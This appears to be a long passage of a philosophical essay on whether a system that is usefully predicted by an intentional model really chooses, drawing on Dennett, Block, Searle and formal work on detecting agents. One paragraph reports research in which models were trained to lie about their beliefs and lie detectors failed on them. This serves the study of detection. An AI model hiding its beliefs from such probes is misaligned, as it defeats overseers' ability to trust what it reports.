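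Block remarked that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers. Dennett accepted that such an accident is logically possible but dismissed it, as he did the possibility of a cow giving birth to a shark.

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's argument for another reason. He agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but he attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. This view has some appeal because the machine could not answer questions about today's news, which its programmers could not have known. Block had replied that Robinson Crusoe would do no better, and that one can be intelligent without knowing any news. A difference in behaviour is also harder to find with the robot with camera eyes, because its list includes a response to every newspaper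 anyone might show it.

### A body controlled from Mars

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a computer on Mars that uses radio to control a body that looks and moves like a human being's. The computer stores an enormous but finite list of what a typical human would do after any given history of stimulation. The body behaves as a person would in every situation, yet Peacocke thought it clearly had no beliefs or desires.

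Peacocke's example combines Block's list with control of the body from a long way away. The distance seems unimportant. In his story "Where Am I?", Dennett imagined that surgeons had removed his brain and kept it in a vat in Houston, where it controlled his body by radio while the body worked underground in Oklahoma. It is unclear where Dennett is, but he plainly still makes his own decisions. So if the body in Peacocke's example seems mindless, the reason must be the list.

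However, the distance creates a problem for the usefulness criterion if we replace the computer with a person. Suppose a Martian woman watches through the body's eyes, considers the menu and makes its mouth order soup. An intentional model of the body predicts it perfectly, but the woman chooses the soup, not the body in the restaurant. Block compared his machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies to everything one says. Nobody thinks the radio is clever, because the person at the other end hears the questions and thinks of the answers. The machine differs from the radio because no signal from the judge ever reaches the programmers.

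Dennett could say that the intentional system here is the woman together with the body, just as the system in his story included the vat and the body. This seems right, but a waiter could not have worked it out from the order. A body that decides for itself looks the same from outside as one that a Martian operates, so someone has to trace the causes to find out which system the successful model describes.

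### The Chinese room

Block's objection applies only to machines whose processing is too simple. John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program, however sophisticated, can't by itself be enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, identifies the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which are excellent answers to the questions. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand Chinese.

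Suppose people outside ask the room whether it would like soup or salad, and the reply is "soup". Searle didn't choose the soup, since he doesn't know that anyone offered it. The people outside could still use an intentional model to predict the room's answers about lunch indefinitely. In The New York Review of Books, Searle attributed to his opponents the thesis that a system really has mental states if it can convince a competent expert that it does, and he meant the room to refute this thesis.

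Many critics, including Dennett, answered that Searle is only part of the system. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese, and the understanding might belong to Searle, the rules and the boxes together. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics could say that he would then contain two systems, one of which understood Chinese, though this is hard to believe of a man who is only following rules about shapes.

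Dennett thought that Searle's example is persuasive mainly because it makes the program seem simple. A program that could hold such a conversation would need a great deal of information about the world, the person it was talking to and its own earlier remarks. If someone told it a joke, it would have to work out why the joke was funny and perhaps why the person had told it. When we imagine a man shuffling cards, we leave all this out. Dennett's reply weakens our confidence that the room understands nothing, but it doesn't show that the room understands anything, because Searle can accept that the program is this complicated and still deny that the room understands.

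Block and Searle disagree about such a program. Both say that nothing in the room understands if the rule book is just a list of complete conversations. But Block thought that some systems in which a person manipulates symbols *are* intelligent, and that intelligence depends on whether the causal relations among a system's states mirror those among our mental states. He had doubts even about a robot that used a built-in description of someone's psychology to work out what that person would say. Asked for its favourite philosopher, the robot might calculate that the person would make the sound "Heraclitus", and then make that sound without having thought about Heraclitus. Block admitted that he had only sketched an argument for this. The robot's calculation might pass through a state for each of the person's thoughts, in which case it is much less obvious than with the tape that nothing in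 the robot is thinking.

Searle later described what the room lacks by distinguishing intrinsic from as-if intentionality. A man who says he is thirsty reports a state he really has, which is about drinking whether or not anyone describes it that way. A gardener who says his lawn is thirsty means only that it behaves in some respects as if it were. Searle also recognised derived intentionality, which things like written sentences have because people use them to mean something. The room behaves only as if it wanted soup, and the characters that leave it mean "soup" in this derived way.

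On this view, successful prediction can never show that a system's intentionality is intrinsic rather than as-if. Searle thought dogs have minds because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of stuff similar to ours. He would accept that a machine has a mind too if it had the causal powers by which brains produce minds, but we would have to know what these powers are to recognise them in silicon.

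Dennett denied that anything has intrinsic intentionality. He described a drinks machine that was designed to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight also works it. Whether the state triggered by that coin wrongly registers a quarter or correctly registers the local coin depends on what people are using the machine for, not on anything inside it. Dennett thought the same is true of us, except that natural selection designed us. If so, our intentionality is also derived, and ascribing beliefs to people is not different in kind from ascribing them to machines.

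In *Get Real*, Dennett also asked what difference the missing ingredient would make. He was then working with engineers at MIT on a humanoid robot called Cog, and he said they wouldn't be impressed to hear that it lacked intrinsic intentionality unless this would make it blunder about or fail to learn something. This is a good question for an engineer, but it doesn't answer Searle, who claimed that the same behaviour could occur without the ingredient. Readers who are sure that their own thirst is about water, however anyone else interprets it, will side with Searle. Dennett replies that this certainty is not evidence of a special kind of intentionality.

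### What a compression test can miss

Dennett could also answer these examples by pointing out that Aunt Bertha's remarks contain a real pattern. Someone could send a friend the contents of the tape in vastly less space by sending a program that worked out what Bertha would say. The machine's behaviour is therefore highly compressible, but the machine stores the long description instead of using the short one.

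A compression test on the machine's remarks therefore can't distinguish it from the real Bertha, just as a user can't distinguish a calculator that multiplies by repeated addition from one that looks up every product in a table. The best short description of either calculator's answers is "it multiplies". The philosopher Tyler Millhouse has pointed out that richer data might distinguish between two such algorithms. If we also record how long each answer takes, we may find that the first calculator needs a hundred times longer to add up six hundred sevens than six sevens, while the second takes about as long over both. A description of how each calculator works will then predict the data better than "it multiplies" alone.

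Timing would also help distinguish Block's machine from a person. A person needs longer to decide whether 91 is a prime number than whether 90 is, but the machine only needs to find the right place on its tape. Its programmers could hide this by recording a suitable pause with each reply. A judge who measured the machine's electricity use would probably still detect it, unless the programmers had disguised that too. There is no obvious point at which to stop adding measurements, and as Millhouse notes, Dennett doesn't say when a set of data is rich enough to establish what really exists.

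We could instead include the machine's internal states in the data. The test would then easily distinguish a search through a tape from whatever happens in Bertha's brain. Dennett's view allows this, but two systems with the same input-output function could then get different verdicts.

In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Millhouse also questions whether compression justifies belief in real patterns. Dennett treats a high-level model as a compressed description of a system's fine-grained behaviour, and Millhouse argues that the way data scientists work complicates this interpretation. One difficulty is that "She wants soup" doesn't let us reproduce the movements of the diner's mouth and hands, whereas "bar code" and a list of exceptions let us reproduce every dot in a frame. If we had to add all these movements to the message, the part about soup might shorten it very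 little. The intentional model is useful largely because it leaves such details out, so anyone who tests it by counting bits must first decide which details matter.

Millhouse proposes asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If a short program can translate the system's physical states into the states that the model describes, the pattern is really there. Block's machine may fail this test. To translate a place on the tape into a set of beliefs, the program would presumably have to read the conversation so far and work out what a woman who had said all this would believe. It would then be doing most of the thinking that the machine doesn't do. But we don't know whether a short program could translate the states of a human brain, so we can't yet be sure that people would pass.

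### Looking for beliefs in language models

Language models are the most important systems to which these arguments might apply, since they can now talk sensibly about almost anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on why people see human qualities in machines, warns that human-like performance doesn't necessarily mean a human-like mind. Users of ELIZA attributed understanding to a program that only responded to key words. Some philosophers have replied that this impression soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a modern model. But Freire and colleagues point out that better performance might just make the same illusion stronger.

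A language model can't be Block's machine, because it is too small to store a reply to every conversation. The largest models with published weights have about a trillion (10<sup>12</sup>) parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while on Block's figures a judge's first remark alone could be any of 10<sup>15</sup> sentences. A model may have memorised many passages, but it must use some more compact method to reply sensibly to new conversations. The calculation that made Block's machine impossible is therefore evidence that a language model does something more interesting than look up stored replies, but it doesn't show that the method involves beliefs.

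Levinstein and Herrmann think that we have to look inside the system to find out. List relied on their argument that true beliefs can help a system to predict text. *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) examines two attempts to look inside. Both used probes, small programs meant to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true from the numbers inside the model as it processes the sentence. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained their probe on sentences that people had labelled true or false. Collin Burns and his colleagues used no labels and searched for a quantity that behaves as a probability should, so that its values for a statement and its negation add up to one.

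Levinstein and Herrmann tried both methods on LLaMA 30b, now an old model, and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. For example, a probe that had learned to recognise true statements did badly when the researchers inserted "not". They also argued that the methods would probably fail even if models had beliefs, because many other properties of a sentence behave much as its truth does. If most people believe a statement, most disbelieve its negation, so a probe that satisfies the rule about probabilities may have found only what people commonly think.

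*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed four conditions that an internal representation should meet, at least to some degree, to count as a belief. It should be accurate about matters we would expect the model to know about. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't represent both a statement and its negation as true. It should be uniform, working the same way for geography as for cookery. The model should also use it, so that changing the representation changes what the model does. Block's machine could pass any behavioural test of accuracy and coherence, but it would have trouble meeting the last two conditions, because no single feature of the tape marks a sentence as one that Bertha believes.

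Recent experiments show how hard such evidence is to get. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed. He checked their beliefs by reading the reasoning they wrote before answering, and confirmed that the hidden beliefs also affected new tasks. He then tested four lie detectors, including two probes. On 31 models that had only received an instruction or incentive to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained liars, every detector that used internal activity or word probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing would give 0.5), partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were readable in that reasoning. He concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

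These failures mean that nobody can yet use evidence from inside a model to reject an intentional model that predicts its behaviour well. The failures are not evidence that models have no beliefs, since the probing method may be wrong. Cooney's own check on the hidden beliefs depended on interpreting text the models produced, which is a version of the intentional stance.

Choosing also requires a system to act on its beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore look for dispositions to act as well as internal representations. They think language models do well on several philosophical accounts of representation, but that the evidence about stable dispositions to act is inconclusive. If a model says it prefers soup in one conversation and salad in the next, for no reason anyone can find, we have little basis for predicting what it will do, even if it has internal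 representations of soup.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers (2025) proposes that a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. He defines quasi-desires similarly. A language model that consistently answers that Paris is the capital of France, and plans journeys accordingly, has the quasi-belief that Paris is the capital, whether or not it has real beliefs or is conscious. Block's machine would presumably have quasi-beliefs too.

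Chalmers leaves open the possibility that real beliefs may require more. In other work from 2025, he encourages researchers to interpret a system's mechanisms as well as its behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, ideally so that they could keep a running log of its thoughts. Levinstein and Herrmann would want the same kind of evidence, especially proof that the model uses what the log records.

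We could extend Chalmers's term to choice and say that a system quasi-chooses if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as choosing. Dennett, Block and Searle could all agree that the tape machine quasi-chose the soup. Dennett would see no use for the prefix "quasi-" with any machine that anyone could build. Block would drop the prefix only if the machine's internal processing were rich enough, which leaves open whether the language models choose. Searle would say that no fact about the models' programs could justify dropping it.

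## Whether the criterion counts too many things as choosing

A defender of the usefulness criterion can set aside Block's tape machine because it would not fit into the universe, but thermostats are harder to dismiss. We can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 °C, believes that it is colder than that, and has two options, turning the boiler on or leaving it off. This intentional model correctly predicts what the thermostat will do. If that is enough for choosing, then thermostats choose, and so do the simplest chess programs. Many people would rather reject the criterion than accept this.

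A stronger form of the objection is that the criterion counts everything as choosing. A system's policy, π, is a complete rule for what it does after every possible history of inputs and outputs. A utility function gives each history a number that represents how much an agent wants it. For any π, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which the system follows π and 0 to all others, so no policy can score higher than π. We can then describe Ishaan's light switch as passing current because it wants current to flow when it is on, and a brick as wanting to lie exactly where it lies.

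A defender could accept the weaker objection by saying that thermostats choose in some very small way and people choose much more. She could not accept the stronger one, because if every system perfectly achieves some goal, the criterion no longer gives us a reason to say that the diner chose and the switch did not.

### From the lectern to the thermostat

Dennett raised the stronger objection himself, using the lectern in front of him as an example. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett faulted this model because he already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and because he had tailored the belief and desire to fit. He could equally have said that the lectern hates the lecture room but fears what lies outside. The trivial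 utility function has the same faults, because nobody can write it down without already knowing the policy it is supposed to explain.

These faults don't rule out every unlikely chooser. Dennett advised gardeners in places with late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. He also said that a clam that believes there is danger will keep its shell closed until it is convinced the danger has passed. He declined to sort such cases into real believers and things that are merely handy to treat as believers. He was interested in the fact that treating them as believers works at least a little, whereas it never helps with a lectern.

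McCarthy ascribed beliefs to thermostats, partly to provoke people who thought that ascribing beliefs to machines was sloppy. He said a thermostat could have three beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and the goal that the room should be all right. He did not think it believed anything else, even that it was a thermostat. Searle found this absurd. In 1980, he asked readers to consider what it would take for a piece of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, hesitant or dogmatic. He added that if thermostats have beliefs, a theory of belief has failed as a theory of the mind, because we wanted it to explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers.

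McCarthy could answer the first complaint by saying that he ascribed only three very simple beliefs to the thermostat. The second complaint is more serious, because even if we agree that a thermostat chooses, we still need to explain the enormous difference between it and a person.

Dennett imagined a series of improvements to a thermostat. At first, we might grant it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the boiler is on. But it has no concept of a boiler or of heat. We could connect the same mechanism to a water tank to control the water level, or to a train to control its speed. So at most it believes that something or other is too much one way or the other.

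Suppose we now give the thermostat an eye that can recognise people huddled together and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. We teach it enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. We let it choose the boiler's fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the seals around the windows. Each addition makes it harder to connect the device to a train and have it work. Eventually we can't think of any other setting in which it would work, and Dennett says that it then has beliefs about heat and about this room. He found no particular moment at which this happens, and he thought that people differ from thermostats only in degree, though very greatly.

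The same additions give the device more to choose between. The original could only turn the boiler on or off, and it did so in response to only one thing. The improved version can respond to a cold room by burning more fuel, switching fuel dealers or having somebody seal a window. To predict which it will do, an observer has to consider what it knows about prices and draughts. This is a good answer to the objection that the criterion treats thermostats and people alike, but it will not satisfy Searle, who would say that the improved device still only behaves as if it had beliefs.

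List ascribes free will only where an intentional model is clearly superior, which excludes both thermostats and chess computers. He argues that we can describe a chess computer as a machine whose states are board positions, with a fixed rule that takes each position to exactly one other. The rule produces the move that is best according to the intentional model, but we can state it without referring to goals or options.

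Such a rule takes one line for a thermostat. Chess has more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible positions, so nobody could write out a move for each one. The only short way to state the rule is that the program makes whichever move its objective function rates highest. List admits in a footnote that someone who needs the objective function to define the rule may not have eliminated choice from the explanation. If so, his reason for excluding the thermostat does not apply to a good chess program.

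### Making an intentional model pay for its length

To answer Dennett's complaint about the lectern, we could revise the criterion to count an intentional model as useful only if it predicts better than a simpler model that leaves out beliefs and goals, and by enough to make up for its extra length. We can measure both the improvement in prediction and the extra length in bits, as with Dennett's frames of dots. If a model gives an event the probability p, the best code based on that model uses log2(1/p) bits to record the event, so events with a lower probability under the model take more bits to record.

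Suppose we watch a system in 20 new situations, with four possible actions in each. A goal model that we wrote down beforehand gives probability 0.9 to each action the system takes. A model without goals gives every action probability 0.25. Stating the goal model takes 30 more bits than stating the model without goals.

| | Model without goals | Goal model |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to record one action | 2 | about 0.15 |
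| Bits to record 20 actions | 40 | about 3 |
| Extra length of the model | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | about 33 |

The goal model saves log2(0.9/0.25) = log2(3.6), or about 1.85 bits, in each situation. Over 20 situations it saves 20 × log2(3.6), or about 37 bits, which is about 7 bits more than its extra length. After 16 situations the saving would still have been slightly less than the extra length, but each further success increases it.

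The goal model makes no mistakes in this example, but at 90% confidence we would expect it to be wrong about twice in 20 situations. If it divides the remaining 10% equally among the other three actions, each mistake loses it almost 3 bits relative to its rival. With two mistakes it gains only about 27 bits, which is less than the 30 it has to make up. It would need about 22 situations, on average, to gain 30.

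For a light switch, a goal model predicts no better than the plain rule about the lever, so no amount of observation will justify its extra length. In the example above, the trivial utility function would predict every action with certainty and save all 40 bits, but it would take more than 40 bits to state. We would have to list what π prescribes in each of the 20 situations. Specifying one of four actions takes 2 bits, so the list takes 40 bits, and we would still have to add that the system wants to follow the list.

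The repair therefore deals with the switch and the trivial utility function, but whether other systems count as choosing depends on which rival the goal model must beat. A goal model of a thermostat would soon predict better than blind guessing, but not better than the rule that the boiler comes on when the room is below 20 °C.

### Agents and devices

We can avoid picking a single rival by comparing all the intentional models we are willing to consider with all the others. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) do this with Bayes' rule in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a system as a device by directly specifying its output for each input, and as an agent by specifying a function that it optimises. An agent may know its environment imperfectly and sometimes fail to take the best action.

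Before observing anything, they give the agent descriptions and the device descriptions a probability of one half each. In the ideal version for devices, they divide that half so that a description ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. They suggest that one could weight goals the same way. If M<sub>a</sub> and M<sub>d</sub> are the weighted average probabilities that the agent and device descriptions give to what the system then does, the probability that it is an agent is M<sub>a</sub>/(M<sub>a</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>).

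Their informal examples show what results they expect. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws explain its motion better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. At the other extreme, the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well by just reacting to the position, without searching ahead. But saying that it wants to win takes only a few words, while a mechanical description would consist mostly of a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

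Orseau and colleagues then tested a simpler version of the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions specified how the triangle would move based on its last move and what was in front of it. In the agent descriptions, it wanted to reach one of the balloons. Their results, converted into odds, are as follows.

| What the triangle did | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
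|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon that it could have reached in 36 | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient journey is stronger evidence of agency than the direct one because its balloon was hard to reach, so a device would have been unlikely to get there by accident. The last row is consistent with Lumifer's view that code that prints one of two words at random is not choosing. But the odds are modest, since neither kind of description predicts random movements well.

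Two other trials show how much the result depends on the models that the observer considers. In one, the triangle headed for a balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to another. The device descriptions explained this better when the agent descriptions allowed only one fixed goal, but the agent descriptions explained it far better when they allowed the goal to change. In the other trial, the triangle followed the walls and was classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues remark that a simple rule for turning seems to make it unnecessary to say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. That may be right, but the calculation did not test it, because the only goals it included were the balloons.

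An agent description can also have only a limited advantage over a device description. A program that works out the best action for a goal and then performs it is a rule from inputs to outputs, so it is also a device description. One general-purpose program of this kind can turn any agent description into a device description for a fixed number of extra bits. If we count only length, the advantage of agent descriptions can therefore never exceed that number, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues point out that this limit becomes much weaker if descriptions also lose weight for taking a long time to compute. List raises the same difficulty in the footnote about the chess computer, since a rule that mentions an objective function can count as either kind of description.

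The paper concludes that we can describe every physical system as an agent or as a device, and that the probability that a system is an agent depends on the observer's background knowledge. This answers the stronger objection, because the light switch gets a low probability even though we can describe it as an agent. Two observers with different knowledge may therefore assign different probabilities to the same system.

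### What a system would do if its actions had other effects

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it isn't trying to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, think that the method of Orseau and colleagues could wrongly classify such a rock as an agent, because the method uses only what a system actually does. They add that the method can't work where a system has very few possible behaviours. If all a system does is go left or right once, the description of its behaviour is already so short that attributing a goal to the system can't shorten it.

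Kenton and colleagues propose instead that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers cared less about price. But the rock would not change if the pipe were wider, and a light switch would pass current the same way if an electrician connected it to a doorbell instead of a lamp.

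Kenton and colleagues illustrate a test for this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times out of four. Its probability of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it tries to go right, and 0.3 if it tries to go left. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, gives the mouse time to learn this, and sees whether it starts going left. She can also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, and then it should aim away from the cheese.

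A further experiment separates what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the mouse wants cheese and cares about the ice only as a means of getting it, it will stop adjusting to changes in the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets any cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies which variables in a system are decisions, which are goals, and which of them belong to the same agent. They assume, for example, that agents respond optimally to every change, although real mice don't, and that only decisions respond to changes in this goal-related way. The theorem shows that experiments can identify the agents in a system that meets these conditions, but we can't use it to prove that everything that adapts is choosing.

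By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally no longer adapts.

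This gives a clear answer about thermostats but an awkward one about game-playing programs. AlphaGo's policy network is the clearest case in which Orseau and colleagues think it useful to ascribe a goal, but it seems to be the sort of finished policy that Kenton and colleagues would not call an agent. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, treats usefulness and adaptation as essentially equivalent. He says a system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals, and also to the extent that it robustly adapts its behaviour to achieve coherent goals in a range of general environments. The two may well go together in people, but someone who regularly loses to the network can usefully describe it in terms of beliefs and goals whether or not it could adapt to a change in the rules.

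In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals so far as this helps us to predict into a score. For a possible goal, they consider every level of success that a system could have in achieving it. For each level, they find the policy that reaches it but is otherwise as random as possible, so that they assume nothing about the system except how well it does. The score is how much better the most predictive of these policies predicts the system's behaviour than a random guess does.

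Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that sees the cheese goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives probability 0.8 to the side with the cheese. Its average log-probability, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2), or about −0.50. A blind guess averages ln(0.5), or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, which is about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, or one bit.

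MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is never negative, does not depend on the units of utility, and is zero if the system's actions can't affect the goal. The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and options, so a system that plays chess well can score far higher than a mouse with one turn to make.

However, a light switch also gets the highest score available to it. If we assign it the goal of keeping the lamp lit exactly when the lever is up, the switch does the only thing that achieves this, so it scores one bit per flick, as much as the perfect mouse. It scores this high because the goal model is compared with a blind guess, not with the rule that current flows when the lever is up. The score measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, which is half of what the repair requires, but it includes no penalty for positing the goal and no comparison with simpler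 explanations.

The score also depends on which goals we allow. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores zero for the goal of getting cheese, but it gets the maximum score if we allow going left as a goal. When nobody knows a system's goal, someone must therefore specify a class of possible goals, or the variables the goal might concern, to use MacDermott and colleagues' measure. If the class included every trivial goal, every system that doesn't act randomly could get the maximum score.

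### One system, many goals

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, study what happens without such restrictions. They describe a system only by its observable behaviour, as something that produces an output, receives an input and may then behave differently. They pair it with an environment in which an event called success may occur at each step. A policy is optimal for that environment if no other policy makes success more likely to occur at least once.

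They prove that a policy is deterministic, meaning that it never leaves anything to chance, if and only if it is the only optimal policy for some environment with a success condition. In general there are many such environments. A light switch is deterministic to a good approximation, so it pursues many goals better than anything else could. The theorem is therefore an exact version of the stronger objection. It excludes only policies that involve chance, and even some of these can qualify if we compare them only with policies that have the same limitations. For example, in a well-known puzzle, an absent-minded driver has to take the second of two exits but can't remember at either one whether he has already passed the other. Any fixed rule fails, but tossing a coin at each exit gives him a one in four chance of success.

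McGregor and colleagues say their work calls into question whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents in principle. This would follow if being an agent required only that some suitable goal exists. A defender of the repair will reply that the goal must also be short enough to state, a requirement the theorem does not consider. But she still has a problem with systems that pass, such as the diner, because many different goals fit their behaviour too.

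Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that she can't identify the diner's real goal by choosing the simplest of these goals. They divided an intentional model into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which represents how the agent turns those wants into actions, including any irrationality. Together, R and p must produce the observed policy π, so p(R) = π.

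Given any pair that does this, we can construct another. We replace R with −R, so that the agent most wants what it used to want least. We also replace p with −p, a planner that handles any reward as the old planner would have handled its opposite. The two changes cancel out, so the new pair produces the same policy, and describing it takes only a few more bits. In the first model, the diner likes soup and is good at getting what she likes. In the second, she loathes soup and reliably orders what she loathes. Both models predict the same order every night, whereas Brown's and Jones's models of Ella disagreed about some of the things she would do.

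Other short pairs are just as unhelpful. One combines a perfectly rational planner with the trivial utility function, and another combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Both are about as short as the shortest description of π, while an account of the diner's actual tastes and weaknesses would probably be longer.

This limits what the repair can show. In the example with 20 situations, the goal model beat a blind guess by 7 bits after its length was counted. The model with the opposite goal and the opposite planner would beat the blind guess by nearly as much. So the comparison can justify using an intentional model without showing which goals to ascribe. And if the rival is the shortest possible description of the policy, no intentional model can beat it by more than a fixed number of bits, for the same reason as with agents and devices.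 The repair can strongly favour an intentional model only if we limit the rivals, for instance to those that somebody could write down and use.

Armstrong (2019) goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He holds that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world. A reader, Veedrac, had objected that although simplicity can't separate the two formal pairs, it might still separate a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who incompetently pursues a bad one. Armstrong replied that the first description merely comes more easily to us, because we predict other people by imagining that they are like us, using abilities that evolved together with our own goals. A being without these abilities might find it simpler to treat people as fully rational, and it could predict everything they did without being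 wrong about them.

Veedrac's objection will appeal to anyone who accepts List's realist version, because it suggests looking for the diner's preferences in her brain. But to interpret a state of her brain as liking soup rather than loathing it, a scientist would have to assume something about how such states lead to action, which is what the planner represents. Dennett avoids the perverse diner by assuming from the start that people are broadly rational and want food, comfort and freedom from pain. This assumption is sensible, but the predictions don't establish it, because the perverse model makes the same predictions.

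What she wants differs between the competent and the perverse models, but she chooses on both, because she has options and takes one because of what she wants. The model with a reward of zero ascribes no wants to her, only a planner that produces her behaviour, so on that model she chooses nothing. This model is short by the theorem's standard, which is only the length of a description and not whether anybody could find it or calculate with it. So to prefer a model on which she chooses, we have to say that it is more useful to someone.

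## Whether "useful" is too vague to draw a line

Suppose someone says that the model in which the diner chooses is more useful, and prefers it for that reason. A critic can fairly ask what "useful" means, including which task the model is useful for, which other model it must outperform, and by how much. The usefulness criterion can't be applied to any system until its defender has answered all three questions, and her answers can change whether the system counts as choosing.

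### Task, rival and margin

Suppose a machine plays a board game in which it always has four possible moves. An intentional model takes a second to apply and predicts the machine's next move correctly 80% of the time. A mechanistic model, which follows the program step by step, takes an hour and is right 99% of the time. A woman playing against the machine with a minute for each move can't use the mechanistic model. Without the intentional model she would have to guess, and she would be right 25% of the time. But an engineer who has a week to find out how the machine will reply in a few important positions should use the mechanistic model, because he has time for it and it is more accurate.

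The opponent and the engineer can agree about the machine but differ over the value of a correct prediction, v, and the value of an hour of work, c. Nothing inside the machine determines either value. If we ignore the one second that the intentional model takes, it is worth 0.8v per prediction, while the mechanistic model is worth 0.99v − c. The mechanistic model is therefore better only if 0.19v is greater than c, that is, if a correct prediction is worth more than about five hours of work.

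*Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) argues that the intentional stance is more prone to error than the physical and design stances but gives informative explanations with much less effort. The paper adds that an observer's interests also matter, and borrows an example from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré. A farmer may say that drought caused a famine, while an international body blames the government for not storing enough food. Both explain the same famine, but only the second explanation points to something a government could do differently next time.

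The choice of rival model also matters. A model that gives a thermostat a goal predicts its behaviour better than blind guessing does, but no better than a rule about the temperature. List requires an intentional model to be "clearly superior" but gives no number for the margin. If an intentional model predicted 80% of a game player's moves correctly and its rival 78%, ten thousand moves would be enough to show that the difference was probably not luck, but few players would go to any trouble for so small a gain.

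### Does choice come in degrees?

A defender may reply that she never promised a sharp line. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, yet some men are plainly bald and others aren't. Dennett and Ishaan both accepted that people differ from simpler systems only in degree. *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, a paper on how people understand other minds, similarly reads Dennett as holding that the use of the intentional stance depends on how far an object behaves as a rational agent would. We could then ask how much a system chooses instead of whether it does.

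This answers the question about the margin well, because a system chooses only slightly if an intentional model of it only slightly outperforms the rival model. But it assumes that we can at least rank systems, and the ranking can depend on the task and the rival. We can see this by imagining a second machine that also has four moves and comparing how much an intentional model adds for each observer.

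| | Intentional model | Mechanistic model | Gain for the opponent | Gain for the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 80%, in a second | 99%, in an hour | 55 points | −19 points |
| Second machine | 70%, in a second | 72%, in a second | −2 points | −2 points |

The opponent can only compare the intentional model of the first machine with guessing, because she has no time for anything else. She therefore judges that the first machine chooses far more than the second, while the engineer ranks it below the second because he loses more by using the intentional model.

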